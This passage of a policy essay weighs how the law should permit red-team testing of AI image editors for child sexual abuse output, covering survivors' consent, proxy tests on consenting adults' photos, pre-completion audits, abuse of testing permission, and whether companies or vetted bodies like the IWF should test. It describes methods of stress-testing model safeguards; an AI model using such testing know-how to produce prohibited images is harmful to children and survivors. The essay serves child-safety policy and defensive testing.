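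Survivors may not all agree. Neither the IWF's announcement nor the government's quotes a survivor. Kale and colleagues advise AI companies to ask survivors what they think about revictimisation and about training data that still contains some abuse images, but do not report any survivors' views on red-teaming. In a survey that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, nearly 70% of the survivors who took part worried that someone would recognise them from the recordings of their abuse. A person with that fear might accept a test that protects other children, or might be appalled that a company had produced another picture resembling them. Ministers should ask survivors before they write the conditions.

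The company in the example reduced this risk by starting from synthetic pictures but could not remove it, because the model might still reproduce someone from its training data. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found only 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated images in a training dataset, so close copying seems uncommon. But the copying was concentrated in images that the dataset contained many times, and abusers recirculate some images for years, so a known victim could be at greater risk than the average figure suggests. A model can also produce a recognisable face without copying a whole photograph.

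Using a real child's photograph as the starting point is much harder to defend. The output would show that child by design, and a parent who consented to a harmless photograph has not consented to this use of it. A testing permission should forbid the practice. Nobody would then know for certain whether the editor treats real photographs as it treats synthetic ones, but the company could compare the two with harmless edits and check whether its filters estimate the children's ages equally well in both.

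### Could lawful substitutes do the job?

If proxies worked well enough, there would be no reason to let anyone create CSAM for a test. Proxies do find obvious failures. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces into nude images, and 70% complied. That is enough to conclude, without using a prohibited image, that the services that complied have inadequate safeguards.

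The invented company should therefore have tested its editor on consenting adults' photographs first. If the editor undressed the adults, the company could have started repairs without making any of the 12 images. A direct test is worth considering only when the editor has passed the lawful tests and the company still has a specific reason to doubt it. By then the editor should rarely fail, so a direct test should create few images.

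This sequence does not work for a product that deliberately allows adult nudity, because the lawful test does not measure its safeguard for children. A direct test would be most useful for such a product, but it could also produce the largest number of prohibited images if the safeguard is poor.

As a third possibility, Kale and colleagues suggest developing audits that stop before the model finishes an image. This could spare reviewers from seeing the material and reduce the legal risk, though a court might still ask whether the unfinished data could become a picture. Such methods would also eventually need checking against real failures, and whoever did that would need permission.

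Kale and colleagues also answer several objections to their general approach, two of which concern legal permission. The first is that child safety only needs better use of existing methods, such as filtering and adversarial testing. They reply that legal and ethical restrictions get in the way of using those methods. The second is that the existing methods would work if lawmakers removed the restrictions. They reply that new policies have to come with technical advances. They are right, but they could have made the point more strongly. Legal permission would let the company run its 1,000 tests, but the reviewer would still have to look at the pictures, and a survivor might still be in one of them.

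Kale and colleagues also consider the view that effort should go to education, victim support and updated criminal laws, and that new safeguards may create a false sense that technology can solve the problem. They again reply that policy and technical work have to go together. Education cannot fix a flaw in an image editor, and the developer would pay most of the cost of testing for one, so it has little excuse for choosing between policy and technical work.

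### Permission as a pretext

An abuser caught with child sexual abuse material might falsely claim to hold it for permitted testing. If testers had to register their plans beforehand, the police could ask anyone found with such material to show a registered plan.

Kale and colleagues note that access to CSAM, unlike access to government secrets, does not depend on a person's security clearance. A testing scheme could borrow the idea of clearance by approving named people as well as companies. Hotlines already assess applicants' psychological suitability, partly to protect analysts and partly to exclude abusers.

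An employee with a valid authorisation could still run more tests than the work needs, or keep copies. The company could make this difficult by having one person run the tests and another hold the files, and by comparing the number of images with the approved limit. The limit of three suggested above would also help, because 40 images are easier to notice as excessive when the limit is three than when it is "as many as necessary".

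### Companies or a few vetted institutions

The company's own team knows the editor best, can test each version as soon as it is ready, and can fix what it finds. An outside institution would need someone to report to, and Mai and colleagues note that AI misuse has no equivalent of the emergency response centres that coordinate the repair of software flaws. Some makers of image tools profit from the capability that a tester would report.

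Giving 20 companies permission would create 20 places where prohibited images are held, each with its own security, backups and reviewers under strain. A few institutions could afford better security and counselling, and could use the same method on every company's model. Kale and colleagues say that people will trust an assessment only if it is free of influences such as product deadlines, which is difficult to promise when the tester's employer has a launch date to meet. They also warn that red teams' tests may not resemble what offenders do. Hotline analysts have seen far more of how offenders behave than most engineers have.

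The workload looks manageable. If 20 companies each submitted 20 versions a year, the institutions would run about eight tests a week. If each test flagged 30 pictures, the reviewers would look at 12,000 a year, while the IWF's analysts review thousands a day. Running the models securely would be harder, since the institutions would need expensive hardware and the companies would have to trust them with unreleased weights.

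The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wants a role in testing models under the new British law. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* describes it as ready to support the tests and asks for compulsory assessment before release, since permitting tests is "not the same as requiring them". The IWF has the analysts and the experience, but its member companies help to fund it, and some of them would be submitting models. It would also have to generate the kind of material it was founded to remove, and could lose some of the public trust that its present permission depends on. A separate testing body that borrowed the IWF's graders and security rules might be better for both the IWF and the testing.

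On balance, vetted institutions should do most of the direct testing. Companies should do the proxy tests and submit a model only after it has passed them. They would still need narrow legal protection for prohibited images that appear unexpectedly, and perhaps for reproducing a failure they cannot fix any other way. This arrangement would be slower, and Thorn's engineers already find it frustrating to wait for someone else to look at the mistakes. But the invented company could have learned from a short report that its editor was unsafe, without keeping any of the 12 images.
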